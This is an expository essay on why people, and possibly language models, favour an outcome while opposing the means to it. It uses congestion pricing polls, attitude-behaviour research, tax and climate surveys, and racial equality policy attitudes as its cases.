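# Favouring an outcome but opposing the means to it, in people and in language models

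## What it means to want an outcome and oppose the means

People often favour an outcome and oppose a policy that would help bring it about. For example, 90% of the New York City voters surveyed by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2018) in March 2018 called traffic congestion a very or somewhat serious problem, but only 42% supported congestion pricing and 52% opposed it. The plan would have charged motorists an extra toll for driving into downtown and midtown Manhattan and spent the money on mass transit.

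Behavioural scientists have often found that people favour an outcome but oppose the means to it, on subjects as far apart as taxes and racial equality. More recently, researchers have put similar questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from text that people wrote. Two poll answers are usually not enough to show that people (or models) contradict themselves, because there are ordinary reasons to want less traffic but not want a toll.

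### Outcomes, means and support

An *endorsed outcome*, also called an "end" or "goal", is a state of affairs that a person or model says it favours. A *means* is a policy or action that would make that outcome more likely. Philosophers use the word about as broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts as a means anything that may help bring an end about, including meeting a precondition (registering for a conference in order to attend it) and taking a step that has only some chance of helping. The congestion toll that began in January 2025 is a means in this sense. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) found that it raised traffic speeds inside the toll zone by 11%.

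People endorse an outcome just by saying that they favour it. They support a means if they judge that, all things considered, somebody should adopt it, which differs from being willing to pay for it themselves. In June 2026, pollsters for the Boston Globe and Suffolk University asked 500 registered voters in Massachusetts whether they would pay to drive downtown if there was less traffic, and 69% said no. The Globe's political reporter took the result as a blow to congestion pricing in Boston. Streetsblog Mass' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City’s Roadways* (2026) objected that the pollsters had never asked about the policy. A train commuter who avoids driving downtown would answer no but might still support the toll.

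A *means-ends gap* is the combination of favouring an outcome and opposing a means to it, whether or not the combination is inconsistent.

### A rule for supporting a means

Whether opposition makes sense depends on what a person expects from the means and what they would have to give up for it. A simple rule puts the two together. Support a means when

increase in the outcome's probability × value of the outcome > cost of the means

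and no better means is available. The increase is the difference between how likely the outcome is with the means and how likely it is without, as the person sees it. Value and cost have to be in the same units. Cost takes in money, trouble, side effects and moral objections, less any other good that the means would do.

Suppose a voter values free-flowing traffic at 100 and thinks a toll would raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.5. The toll's expected benefit to this voter is then 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the voter rates the toll's drawbacks at 40 on the same scale, they outweigh the benefit by 10, and opposing the toll is consistent with wanting free-flowing traffic. If the voter wants free-flowing traffic just as much but rates the drawbacks at 20, the benefit outweighs them by 10, and opposing the toll is puzzling.

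A change of belief can have the same effect as a change of cost. With a cost of 20, the voter breaks even at an increase of 0.2, so a voter who expects an increase of only 0.15, worth 15, should say no. The cost can include moral objections as well as money. For example, a cost of 40 might be 20 in tolls and another 20 because the voter thinks it wrong to charge people who have no train to take.

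The condition about better means also matters in New York. When Quinnipiac asked voters in 2018 how they would prefer to raise money for mass transit, 66% chose a tax on incomes above a million dollars and 21% chose the toll. Someone who mainly wants better trains, and thinks the tax could pay for them, has a reason to oppose the toll. The tax is a poor substitute for the toll if someone wants faster streets. If another measure is already certain to achieve the goal, the increase in the rule is zero, so any drawback is reason enough to oppose the means.

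The rule is rough in that it treats a moral objection as a drawback to be weighed against the benefits. Some people don't think of moral objections that way. Way observes in *Instrumental Rationality* that nobody ought to take a means that would be wicked or crazy, whatever their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a college that can improve its policy only if someone kills the old don who vetoes every change. We can keep the rule by treating the murder as a drawback that no benefit could outweigh, but then we give up the idea that the person is weighing anything.

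### Four reasons for a gap

Someone may favour an outcome but oppose the means to it because of what the means costs, because they doubt it works, because they object to the means itself, or because their preference depends on the question. New Yorkers' answers about the toll over the years show signs of all four.

Cost is the most obvious reason to want an outcome but oppose the means. New York's congestion toll charges most drivers who enter the zone $9 a day, and someone who drives in every weekday can want emptier streets but find that too expensive. Cost probably does not explain everyone's opposition, though. In a Quinnipiac poll of August 2007, 50% of Staten Island voters opposed a congestion toll and 45% supported it, even if the money would prevent transit fare increases. Streetsblog NYC's *New Pricing Poll Hits the Spin Cycle* (2007) quoted a campaign group, Transportation Alternatives,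 which questioned this result because Staten Islanders would almost never pay the fee. The group suspected that voters lacked information.

Doubt was widespread by the time the toll became law. About a day after New York State approved it in early April 2019, the press was already covering what Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2019) called a backlash, set off by a new Quinnipiac poll. According to 1010 WINS's *Majority of NYC residents oppose congestion pricing in poll*, 54% of city voters opposed the toll and 52% said that it would not reduce traffic effectively. The speeds that Cook and colleagues measured six years later suggest that the doubters were mistaken. Being mistaken does not make them inconsistent, because consistency depends on *perceived effectiveness*, which is how far someone believes that a means would bring about the outcome. Voters can also doubt the promises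 attached to a means. In March 2008, 59% supported the toll if the money went to mass transit, but 54% thought it unlikely that the money would go there.

In the same 2008 poll, voters objected to the means itself, agreeing by 58% to 36% that the toll would unfairly tax people who live outside Manhattan. In *Q Poll* (2008), Streetsblog NYC was not sure how this fit with majority support for the toll. The two are consistent under the support rule, since a voter can count the unfairness against the toll and still think it worth having.

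Support also varies with the wording of the question. In August 2007, support was 57% when pollsters said that the fees could prevent fare rises and 36% when they mentioned no benefit. A voter may sensibly accept a toll that holds down fares and refuse one offered with no stated benefit, so this is weaker evidence of a shifting preference than it looks. Two polls from March 2025 offer better evidence. Siena College found that 42% of the city's voters wanted the toll to stay and 35% wanted it gone, as Mass Transit's *NY* (2025) reported, while the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found voters opposed to it by 54% to 41%. Perhaps some people who dislike the toll would still not go to the trouble of removing it. But the pollsters reached different people, so these figures don't show whether any one person would have given both answers. Experimenters can find out by questioning the same people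 twice, as they do in work on preference reversals, where people switch between two options when the form of the question changes.

### When a gap is an inconsistency

Philosophers have a strict account of inconsistency about means and ends. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends the means, and does not intend the means. This is one case of a wider kind of incoherence, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip illustrate in *Structural Rationality* with a cook who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any one of these beliefs might be reasonable, but holding all three is incoherent.

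Each part of that definition exempts someone who might otherwise seem incoherent. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly may be planning to go by sea. A new doctoral student who doesn't yet intend to file the final paperwork may trust herself to form that intention when the dissertation is done. The philosopher Joseph Raz notes that, with all these qualifications, opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

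Poll respondents hardly ever meet the definition, because they favour an outcome without intending to bring it about. A looser test suits them better. On the support rule, a means-ends gap is an inconsistency only if all of the following hold:

- The same person favours the outcome and opposes the means, at the same time.
- The person believes that the means would make the outcome more likely.
- By the person's own reckoning, that increase is worth more than the means costs, moral objections included.
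- The person does not believe that a better means is available.
- The person's answers stay put when the wording or form of the question changes.

If the last condition fails, a respondent's two answers may still be inconsistent, but they are about the same thing, so researchers learn little from them about goals and means. The third condition is the hardest to check, since researchers seldom know what drawbacks a respondent thinks a policy would have or how much they care about its goal. Researchers can ask, or design a choice with the same drawbacks whichever way the person answers.

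An inconsistency between a person's attitudes does not show which of them is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways for someone who is incoherent in the strict sense to become coherent: intend the means, drop the end, or give up the belief that connects them. A voter who wants less traffic but opposes a toll could likewise accept the toll, decide that traffic is not so bad, or decide that the toll would fail. Some people seem to take the second option for a poor reason, doubting that a problem is serious because they dislike the remedy. Psychologists call this solution aversion.

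### What poll totals can and cannot show

The first condition, that one person holds both views, is hard to establish from totals alone. Suppose that out of 100 people, 80 want an outcome, 40 support a means to it, and the other 60 oppose the means. If all 40 supporters want the outcome, the other 40 people who want it oppose the means. If instead the 20 people who do not want the outcome all support the means, perhaps for the revenue, then only 20 of the 80 who want the outcome support the means, and the other 60 oppose it. So the share of people with a means-ends gap could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

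In New York in 2018, 90% of voters called traffic a serious problem and 52% opposed the toll, so between 42% and 52% held both views.

This does not mean that any of them were inconsistent. The 2019 poll illustrates this well because it included a question about whether the toll would reduce traffic. Of every 100 voters, 90 called traffic serious, 54 opposed the toll, and 52 said it would not reduce traffic. As many as 52 of the 54 opponents could have been people who said the toll would not work, and the other 2 could have been among the 10 voters who did not call traffic serious. The totals are therefore consistent with no voter having called traffic serious, thought the toll would reduce it, and opposed it, and almost as consistent with 48% having done so.

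Taxes and public spending are the best-known case of the problem. Lindqvist, Persson and Sundell (2025) describe a long-standing finding that US citizens seem to want both lower taxes and expanded services. When a New York Times survey found that people wanted lower taxes, no spending cuts and a smaller deficit, Levine, in *private opinion polls*, thought that few individuals had probably given inconsistent answers and that the inconsistency came from adding the answers together. Suppose 100 people consider three demands, any two of which can be met together, but not all three. Thirty people make the first and second demands, thirty the second and third, thirty the first and third, and ten make none. Each demand then has 60% support, although nobody has made all three.

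Some people surely want lower taxes and no cuts to services, and even they may have a reason. *How big a budget do the people prefer?* points out that early pollsters asked about taxes and spending separately, and that respondents thought, perhaps reasonably, that governments could use their money much more efficiently.

### Weakness of will

A person who fails to do what would serve their own goals may be weak-willed rather than opposed to the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* uses the term for acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of which option is best overall. Way uses the example of a person who decides to give up smoking, for whom it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes. A weak-willed smoker agrees that he should stop buying them but buys a packet anyway. A smoker with a means-ends gap wants to give up but opposes the means,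 perhaps because he thinks that keeping a packet in the drawer will calm him.

The philosopher Richard Holton proposed another account of weakness of will, as revising one's resolutions too readily. *What in the world is weakness of will?* concedes that he went too far in claiming that people ordinarily mean only this by the phrase. On either account, weakness of will differs from a means-ends gap, since someone who abandons a resolution to stop buying cigarettes must at some point have favoured stopping. Because the difference lies in what people favour, a researcher who observes only what they do cannot tell the two apart. A driver who wants less traffic but takes the car every morning might oppose any limit on driving, or might think that she ought to take the train.

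### How developers train a language model

Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, one word or piece of a word at a time. The result is a *base model*, and its output depends heavily on whose writing it seems to be completing. Given the opening of an editorial for or against a road toll, it will tend to continue arguing for the same side. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by *finetuning* it on example answers, which is called instruction tuning, and usually also on feedback about its own answers, so that answers with high ratings become more likely. A means-ends gap in an assistant's answers could come from the human text used in pretraining or from the finetuning. To investigate which, researchers can put the same questions to the base model and the assistant.

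## Wanting the goal but not its cost

Social scientists have long compared what people say with what they do. Most of this work concerns *attitudes*, meaning how strongly someone is for or against something. The oldest interpretation of a mismatch is that people's behaviour contradicts their words and shows that they don't really want what they claim to want. A rival interpretation is that they do want it, but not enough to do what it requires.

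### Words and deeds

Between 1930 and 1932 the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common, and LaPiere expected many hotels and restaurants to refuse his companions. Only one of the 251 places they visited, a rather poor auto camp, refused them. In 72 of the 184 restaurants and cafés, he thought the staff treated them better than ordinary guests. Six months later he wrote to the places they had visited and asked whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

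LaPiere's innkeepers were more tolerant in practice than in their letters. In a later experiment, Linn found the reverse in many people, which is closer to a means-ends gap. Linn asked white women whether they would pose with a black man for a photograph that would circulate widely. Later the women had to decide whether to consent to such a photograph, supposedly for a racial integration programme. The two answers did not match for 59% of them, and the mismatch was largest among women who had initially expressed more favourable attitudes.

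The psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed many studies like these in 1969. He concluded that attitudes were much more likely to have little or no relation to behaviour than a close one, and this started a dispute among scholars, as Frymier and Nadler (2017) recount in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*. Another review, *Attitudes and behavior*, reported that most studies had found a positive relation, large enough to suggest that attitudes matter but too small for researchers to rely on what people say instead of observing what they do.

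LaPiere may not have thought he had found a conflict between attitudes and behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers commonly misread him. If an attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, the innkeepers showed their attitudes at the front desk, and the questionnaire failed to measure them. LaPiere also compared establishments rather than individuals, so an owner may have answered the questionnaire after a clerk had admitted the guests.

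### Easy acts and hard acts

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that much of the apparent conflict was *pseudo-inconsistency*, because two acts can express the same attitude even when one is much harder than the other. An innkeeper who dislikes Chinese guests can easily write "no" in reply to a letter. Turning away a polite couple at the desk is harder, since it may cause a scene and certainly loses a sale. A very prejudiced innkeeper will do both, an unprejudiced one will do neither, and one in between will refuse by letter but accept the couple in person.

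It would make no sense for an innkeeper to accept Chinese guests by letter but refuse them in person, because refusing in person is harder than refusing by letter. Only one place turned LaPiere's party away, so at most one can have shown this pattern.

For most goals, agreeing is easier than acting. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, describe an environmentalist who might say publicly that humans cause climate change, vote for candidates with a good environmental record, recycle cardboard and give up meat. Someone who does the first three but still eats meat cares about the environment, but less than someone who does all four. They compare this to a mathematics test, on which nobody is surprised if a pupil can add but can't integrate.

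Campbell assumed a strict order, in which anyone who does a hard act also does every easier one. People are not that tidy. Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig loosened the assumption in 2010 with a formula that psychologists already used for ability tests, the Rasch model:

log-odds of an act = strength of attitude − difficulty of the act

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person does the act. If attitude and difficulty are equal, the log-odds are 0 and p is 0.5. If a person's attitude has a strength of 1, an easy act with a difficulty of −1 has log-odds of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a probability of about 0.88. A hard act with a difficulty of 2 has log-odds of 1 − 2 = −1 and a probability of about 0.27. If the easy act is agreeing with a goal and the hard act is making a sacrifice for it, this person will usually agree but not make the sacrifice, even though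 their attitude is the same in both cases.

The model assumes that, among people with equally strong attitudes, those who do one act are no more or less likely to do the other. The probability of doing only one of the acts is then the probability of doing that act multiplied by the probability of not doing the other.

| Strength of attitude | Does the easy act | Does the hard act | Easy act only | Hard act only |
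|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Almost two thirds of the people in the middle row would say yes to the goal and no to the sacrifice. In every row, before rounding, people are about 20 times as likely to do only the easy act as to do only the hard one. This ratio is e³ because the acts differ in difficulty by 3, and it doesn't depend on how strongly anybody feels. Linn's result also fits, because only the women who had happily agreed to the imaginary photograph had much room to become less willing when the photograph was real.

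### Does the model define inconsistency away?

The obvious objection is that one can use the model to excuse almost anyone. If many people praise recycling but few recycle, then recycling must be difficult, and the evidence that it is difficult is that few people recycle. In LaPiere's results, the innkeepers' odds of refusing were 118 to 10 by letter and 1 to 250 in person. If we assume that all the innkeepers were equally prejudiced, the model can fit these odds by making refusal in person about 8 units harder than refusal by letter, which is more than twice the distance between the two acts in the table. It could fit any other pair of totals just as easily.

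Campbell thought his proposal might be circular, since researchers would infer attitudes from the same behaviour the attitudes were supposed to explain. Kaiser and Wilson answer that researchers can measure an attitude with one set of acts and then use it to predict different ones. They tried this with a survey of 2,257 Americans from the 1984 presidential election, using 44 reactions to the two candidates, such as whether Ronald Reagan set a good example or made the respondent feel proud. They combined these into a single scale, running from support for Walter Mondale to support for Reagan. The scale accounted for 72% of the variation in how people later said they had voted. Knowing a voter's position on the scale raised the probability of correctly naming the candidate they had chosen from 0.58 to 0.87.

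This answers the charge of circularity well, but it is little evidence about difficulty, because a vote for Reagan took about as much effort as a vote for Mondale. Kaiser and Wilson also say that they had no prior expectation about which of the 44 reactions would be hardest to express, although their method normally requires one. That requirement matters because a prediction based on time and trouble, such as that cycling to work is harder than recycling paper, can be proved wrong.

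The model can also fail if no set of difficulties fits people's behaviour well, as would happen if many people gave up their cars but would not sort their rubbish. Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel, in *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?*, tested whether words and deeds belong on one scale. They sent questionnaires to 5,000 residents of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt and got 787 back, with answers about 50 environmentally friendly actions and 48 opinions and intentions about similar behaviour. A scale built only from the deeds and a scale built only from the opinions and intentions correlated at 0.83, after a correction for measurement error. That is far from Wicker's view that attitudes have little or no relation to behaviour. However, the deeds were self-reported, and people who exaggerate their concern for the environment may also exaggerate how much they recycle.

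Even if the model fits, that does not show that people fail to act because of cost in the ordinary sense. In the model, difficulty is anything that makes an act rarer among people with equally strong attitudes. That could be the price or the embarrassment, but also a widespread belief that the act is useless or wrong. The model also gives an act the same difficulty for everyone, although a toll costs a daily driver a lot and a train commuter nothing. Kaiser and Wilson accept that researchers must check in each setting whether the difficulty is the same for everyone.

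The model therefore supports only the limited conclusion that doing less than one's words suggest is not in itself a sign of inconsistency. It cannot be used to show that anyone is consistent, because a person who values a goal above the drawbacks of a means, but refuses the means anyway, would look just like a person with a weaker attitude.

### General attitudes and specific acts

The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein had another explanation for the weak relations in Wicker's review. They argued that researchers had often asked about one thing and observed another. An attitude or an act has a target, an action, a context and a time. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed the evidence in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* and concluded that attitudes predict behaviour strongly only if at least the target and the action match. Psychologists now call this the principle of compatibility.

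LaPiere's study fails the test because he asked in his letter about Chinese people in general, whereas the clerks had met two particular travellers with a white American. A question about "the environment" also fails if the researcher then counts who takes the bus to work in March. Asking people how they feel about taking the bus to work in March would predict that better.

General attitudes predict what people do across many situations better than they predict a single act, partly because people with the same goal pursue it by different means. According to *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries Derived From Atheoretically Compiled Opinions*, researchers have to look at a range of things people might do for the environment to find out how committed they are to protecting it. A person who eats meat may cycle everywhere, for example. People also tend to choose the cheaper and more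 convenient means first, so we would expect someone who wants the goal but also has other uses for their money to use several cheap means and refuse an expensive one.

A means-ends gap nearly always involves a mismatch of this kind. "Less traffic" and "a $9 toll" are different targets, so wanting less traffic should predict support for the toll only weakly, even if every voter is consistent. The compatibility principle predicts this weak relationship but doesn't explain why a particular voter opposes the toll.

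Kaiser and Wilson see their election result as a challenge to this view because they predicted a single vote from a broad measure of attitude. The challenge looks weak, since liking Reagan and voting for him have the same target, and Ajzen and Fishbein could also have expected a strong relation between them.

### More services and lower taxes

Taxes seem to be the plainest case of people wanting a goal without its cost. In 1979 the political scientist Jack Citrin asked in the title of an article whether people want something for nothing. A year earlier, Californians had voted to cap their property taxes in what became known as a tax revolt. Many people who wanted lower taxes did not want fewer services. Ladd, Potter and colleagues (1979), in *The Polls*, reviewed surveys from the time and found that many Americans were unhappy with how much tax they paid, but also with how the government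 used the money, and that trust in government was falling.

Some researchers still ask about spending on its own. In the General Social Survey of American adults, interviewers read out a list of problems and ask whether the country spends too much, too little, or about the right amount on each. In 2018, 71.6% of people said "too little" about health and 7.1% said "too much", according to NORC, which runs the survey. Interviewers first say that none of these problems can be solved easily or inexpensively, but they do not mention a tax, according to the wording Kenworthy quotes in *The Good Society*. Someone who answers "too little" may be willing to pay more, may want the money to come from another programme, or may not have thought about it.

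In *The "More for Less" Paradox* (1985), Welch examined how people thought the government could pay for what they wanted, using a survey of more than 900 households in a midwestern state from February to April 1983. People wanted more spending on a wide variety of services and also lower taxes. They did not see a contradiction, because they believed that the government already had enough money and could move it between programmes or charge users fees for services.

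A respondent can consistently ask for more services and lower taxes if she believes the government wastes enough money, even if that belief is badly wrong. Suppose she thinks it wastes 20 of every 100 dollars it collects, so that useful services cost 80. She can ask for 10% more services, which would cost 88, and a 10% tax cut, which would leave 90, and still expect 2 dollars to be left over.

Welch asked the same households about taxes, spending and where the money should come from, so her survey reveals much more about individuals than poll totals do. She concluded that fewer people want a "free lunch" than a simple comparison of the totals would suggest. But some people may want lower taxes and more services first, and then come to believe in government waste because that belief makes the two seem compatible. A single survey can't show whether the wish or the belief came first.

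*How big a budget do the people prefer?* describes how pollsters moved from asking about benefits and personal costs separately towards questions that helped respondents weigh one against the other. In May 1979, when pollsters asked Americans to consider services and taxes together, 39% chose less of both, and 85% chose either that or about the same as now. At most 15% can have wanted more of both, so there was little demand for a larger government when the question included taxes.

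A forced choice like this shows which combination each person prefers, but it cannot show whether anyone is inconsistent. It gives people no way to say that they want both lower taxes and more services, or that they think the government could provide more for less, as Welch's respondents did. Researchers would have to ask the same people both the separate questions and the combined one to learn how many give up one of their demands when they have to choose.

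### Paying for climate action

The largest survey to ask people about both a goal and its personal cost is about climate change. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 89% wanted more political action on climate change and 86% agreed that people should try to fight global warming, but 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight it. In most countries, interviewers questioned a random sample of about 1,000 residents aged 15 or over, by telephone in rich countries and in person in poor ones, according to the University of Bonn's announcement, *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024).

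*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reprints a question that asked people if they would be willing to "contribute 1% of your household income every month to fight global warming". Interviewers explained that this meant $1 of every $100, but did not say who would receive the money or how the recipient would spend it.

Since 89% wanted more political action and 31% did not say yes to the payment, between 20% and 31% of people must have wanted the action without agreeing to pay. They could refuse to contribute alone and still support a law that made everyone pay, without any inconsistency. For example, a household that earns $60,000 a year might value a stable climate at a million dollars. Its contribution would be $600 a year. On the support rule, the payment is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of a stable climate by more than 0.0006, and no single household's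 money could do that. The law would cost this household the same $600, but if it raised the probability by 0.1, it would be worth $100,000 to them.

By this reasoning, the answers that need explaining are those of the 69% who said yes. Some may feel a duty to contribute regardless of how much difference it makes, and some may have imagined everyone contributing together. If so, their expectations of other people matter, and these tend to be too pessimistic. Our World in Data reports that when the survey's respondents guessed what share of people in their own country would give 1%, the average across countries was only 43%. And some who said yes might not actually pay, since agreeing in an interview is an easy act in Campbell's sense and paying every month is a hard one.

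A better test is to let people choose between keeping real money and donating it. The supplement to *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024) compares Americans' answers about giving 1% of their income with how much they donated to a climate charity. It uses 2,000 people from an earlier study, who could give up to $450. This comparison can show whether people who say yes are more generous than people who say no, but not how many would keep up monthly payments, since giving away part of a windfall is easier than giving up part of a salary.

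Support also seems to fall as the request gets more demanding. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, found that across 63 countries, belief in climate change averaged 85.7%, support for climate policies averaged 72.2%, and 56.9% of people were willing to share climate information on social media. Belief varied little between countries, but willingness to share ranged from 17.6% in Latvia to 93.3% in Kenya. Posting takes about the same time and money everywhere, so if difficulty explains the range, most of that difficulty must be social, such as worry about what one's friends will think.

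Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, write that many people who believe in climate change are not acting on their beliefs. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because someone can believe that the climate is changing without wanting to stop it, or want to stop it without wanting to make sacrifices to do so.

Carbon taxes allow a more direct test, because researchers can specify the price. In *Supporting and expressing support for environmental policies*, Kaiser, Gerdes and König treat approving of a policy as an act that can be easy or hard, like any other. People approve if their commitment to the environment is strong enough to outweigh the burden the policy would place on them. Gerdes, Bauske and Kaiser (2023), in *A general explanation for environmental policy support*, applied this idea to several versions of a carbon tax in a study of 8,166 people in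 Germany. They concluded that 36% were committed enough to approve of a carbon tax whatever its details. Approval rose to only 48% for the most popular combination of tax level and use of the revenue, a gain of about 12 percentage points.

In a survey experiment with 15,000 Germans, Goerg, Pondorfer and Stöhr (2023, *Public support for more ambitious climate policies*) varied how ambitious a climate policy was and found that support fell as ambition rose. Because this was an experiment, it is better evidence that the policy itself changed people's answers than a comparison between people with different attitudes would be. But it gives only an average effect, so it doesn't identify which people wanted the goal but objected to the cost. The drop was larger when the description focused on higher carbon prices than when it focused on a mix of policies to reduce emissions. A higher carbon price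 makes the cost obvious, which may fully explain the difference, but some people may also have thought the mix would work better.

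## Agreement with racial equality and opposition to policies for it

Some people favour racial equality but oppose policies for it. Unlike a carbon tax, racial equality has no set price, so it is harder to separate cost from their other reasons for opposing these policies. Researchers have argued for decades about whether racial prejudice is one of those reasons.

People show a *principle-implementation gap* when they agree with a principle, such as racial equality, but oppose policies meant to realise it. It is a means-ends gap in which the outcome they favour is a moral ideal. Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae (2017), in *The Principle-Implementation Gap in Attitudes Towards Racial Equality*, call it an apparent paradox that white Americans accept equality as an ideal but reject measures designed to achieve it.

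### American surveys since the 1940s

In the early 1940s, 68% of white Americans said that black and white children should go to separate schools, and 54% said that white people should have preference in jobs. By 1995, 96% said that black and white children should go to the same schools. *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century* (Bobo, 2001) describes this as a change in fundamental norms.

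White support for government action did not rise in step with support for racial equality in principle. *A Portrait of African American and White Racial Attitudes* (Krysan and Moberg, 2016) reports that white support for spending on programmes for black people and for preferential treatment in jobs peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, and has stayed at about the same low level since the 1980s. In 1978, the sociologist Mary Jackman had already found that well-educated white people were more likely than others to favour integration in the abstract, but no more likely to favour applying it.

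Much of the evidence comes from pairs of questions that Howard Schuman and colleagues tracked over several decades. In shortened form, some of them are:

| | Principle | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Should white and black students go to the same schools or separate ones? | Should the federal government make sure that they go to the same schools, or is it none of its business? |
| Jobs | Should black people have an equal chance at any job, or should white people come first? | Should the federal government make sure that black people get fair treatment, or leave it to states and local communities? |
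| Housing | Do white people have a right to keep black people out of their neighbourhoods? | Would you vote for a law that lets homeowners refuse to sell to black people, or one that forbids it? |

The wording accounts for some of the gap. A woman who wants fair treatment at work and trusts her state to enforce it will say that the federal government should leave the matter alone, even though she doesn't oppose government action in general. Some of the policies also aim for more than the questions about principle cover. Someone could say in 1995 that black and white children should go to the same schools and mean only that no law should keep them apart. Busing children from one district to another is meant to produce classrooms that are actually mixed, and many white people were less keen on those. The higher a school's share of black pupils, the less willing they were to send their own children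 there.

Some people who said they agreed with the principle of racial equality may not have meant it. Krysan and Moberg warn that part of the improvement may reflect a change in which answers people think are acceptable. A respondent who only pretends to favour equality has no means-ends gap, because he doesn't want the outcome.

*The Polls-Trends* article *The Polarization of White Racial Attitudes and Support for Racial Equality* reports a marked recent rise in white American Democrats' support for policies promoting racial equality, at times to about the level among black Americans, although some opposition remains.

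### South Africa after apartheid

South Africa is a useful comparison because its government adopted a wide range of policies to undo the effects of apartheid. Dixon, Durrheim and Tredoux (2007), in *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality*, telephoned a random sample of mobile phone users and analysed the answers of 1,556 black and 361 white South Africans. For employment, education and land, they asked about the principle of equality, a *compensatory* policy, which helps disadvantaged people to compete, and a *preferential* policy, which favours them directly. In employment, the compensatory policy was skills training for black people and the preferential one was affirmative action.

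Few white respondents opposed the principles. Their average opposition to the policies was about 27 percentage points higher than to the principles, so at least 27% of them opposed a typical policy without opposing the principle behind it. In all three areas, they objected more to preferential policies than to compensatory ones. Among black respondents, the difference was only about 6 points and came almost entirely from the preferential policies.

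The interviewers also asked how often people had talked with members of the other race in the past week, both casually and as friends. White people with more contact were less opposed to the policies, but black people with more contact were more opposed to some of them. Both relationships were modest. Contact might change minds, or white people who already support the policies might be more willing to make black friends, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. To explain the result among black respondents, Dixon, Durrheim and Tredoux suggest that friendships with white people may make them sympathise with those who lose from the policies or weaken their political activism.

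### Support for diversity

Americans also praise diversity more than they support policies to promote it. *Most Americans prefer a more diverse nation than the one they currently live in* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey in which a large majority said they would like their country to be more ethnically, racially and religiously diverse than it is. *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans’ Diversity Attitudes* (Rajasekar, Stewart and Hartmann, 2024) measures the gap for each of 2,521 people in a 2014 survey. It scores each person from 0 to 15 on support for the principle of diversity and from 0 to 15 on support for policy, using five questions for each score. The average was 12.06 for principle and 5.25 for policy.

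The average gap, 6.8 points, was larger among white respondents (7.45) than among Hispanic (6.40) or black respondents (4.66), and larger among strong Republicans (8.02) than among strong Democrats (5.77), but it was sizeable in all of these groups. Rajasekar and colleagues tried to predict the gap from many traits and attitudes, including age, income, race, party and prejudice. Together these explained only 17% of the variation in the gap, compared with 31% of the variation in the principle scale and 32% in the policy scale.

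That 17% is less surprising than it looks, because subtracting one imperfect scale from another adds their errors together. If we take the reported internal consistency of the scales (0.72 and 0.67) as their reliability, the errors contribute

2.41² × (1 − 0.72) + 3.33² × (1 − 0.67) ≈ 5.3

to a total variance of 3.48² ≈ 12.1, where 2.41, 3.33 and 3.48 are the standard deviations of principle, policy and gap. On this rough calculation about 44% of the variation is noise, which no trait could predict, and the list explains around 30% of the rest. So the gap really is widespread, but it's not as unrelated to who people are as the 17% suggests.

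The size of the gap is harder to interpret. A high score can be easier to reach on one scale than on another with the same endpoints, and approving of religious freedom, an item on the principle scale, is about as easy as an act can be in Campbell's sense. The principle scale also includes the statement "Everyone is treated equally", while the policy scale includes special consideration for African Americans in hiring and admissions. A person who takes equal treatment to mean ignoring race will call the statement very important and reject special consideration. These answers are consistent, but they widen the measured gap. People with no opinion about affirmative action also received the same score as people who opposed it.

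### Prejudice and group interests

Perhaps white people oppose these policies because they still dislike black people or think badly of them. Bobo reports that in the 1990 General Social Survey, 62% of white respondents rated black people as lazier than white people. Using three national surveys and one in Los Angeles, the psychologist David Sears and colleagues concluded in 1997 that much of the opposition to racially targeted policies came from *symbolic racism*, a newer kind of prejudice that mixes negative feelings about black people with conservative values that are not themselves about race. They also concluded that non-racial considerations were not the main source of the opposition.

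Jackman's explanation relies less on dislike. Wodtke, in *Are Smart People Less Racist?* (2016), sets out her argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. White people as a group benefit from racial inequality, so they have an interest in keeping it.
2. Groups in this position develop beliefs that make their advantages seem fair. Nobody has to plan this.
3. Once black people openly resist inequality, expressing prejudice becomes risky, because it provokes further resistance.
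4. Endorsing equality in principle soothes the conflict and costs little, whereas policies that redistribute jobs or school places cost a lot.
5. White people will therefore tend to reject open prejudice and endorse equality, but oppose the policies that threaten their position.

If this is right, many white people with a principle-implementation gap either don't want equality very much or want their advantages more than equality, so they are not contradicting themselves.

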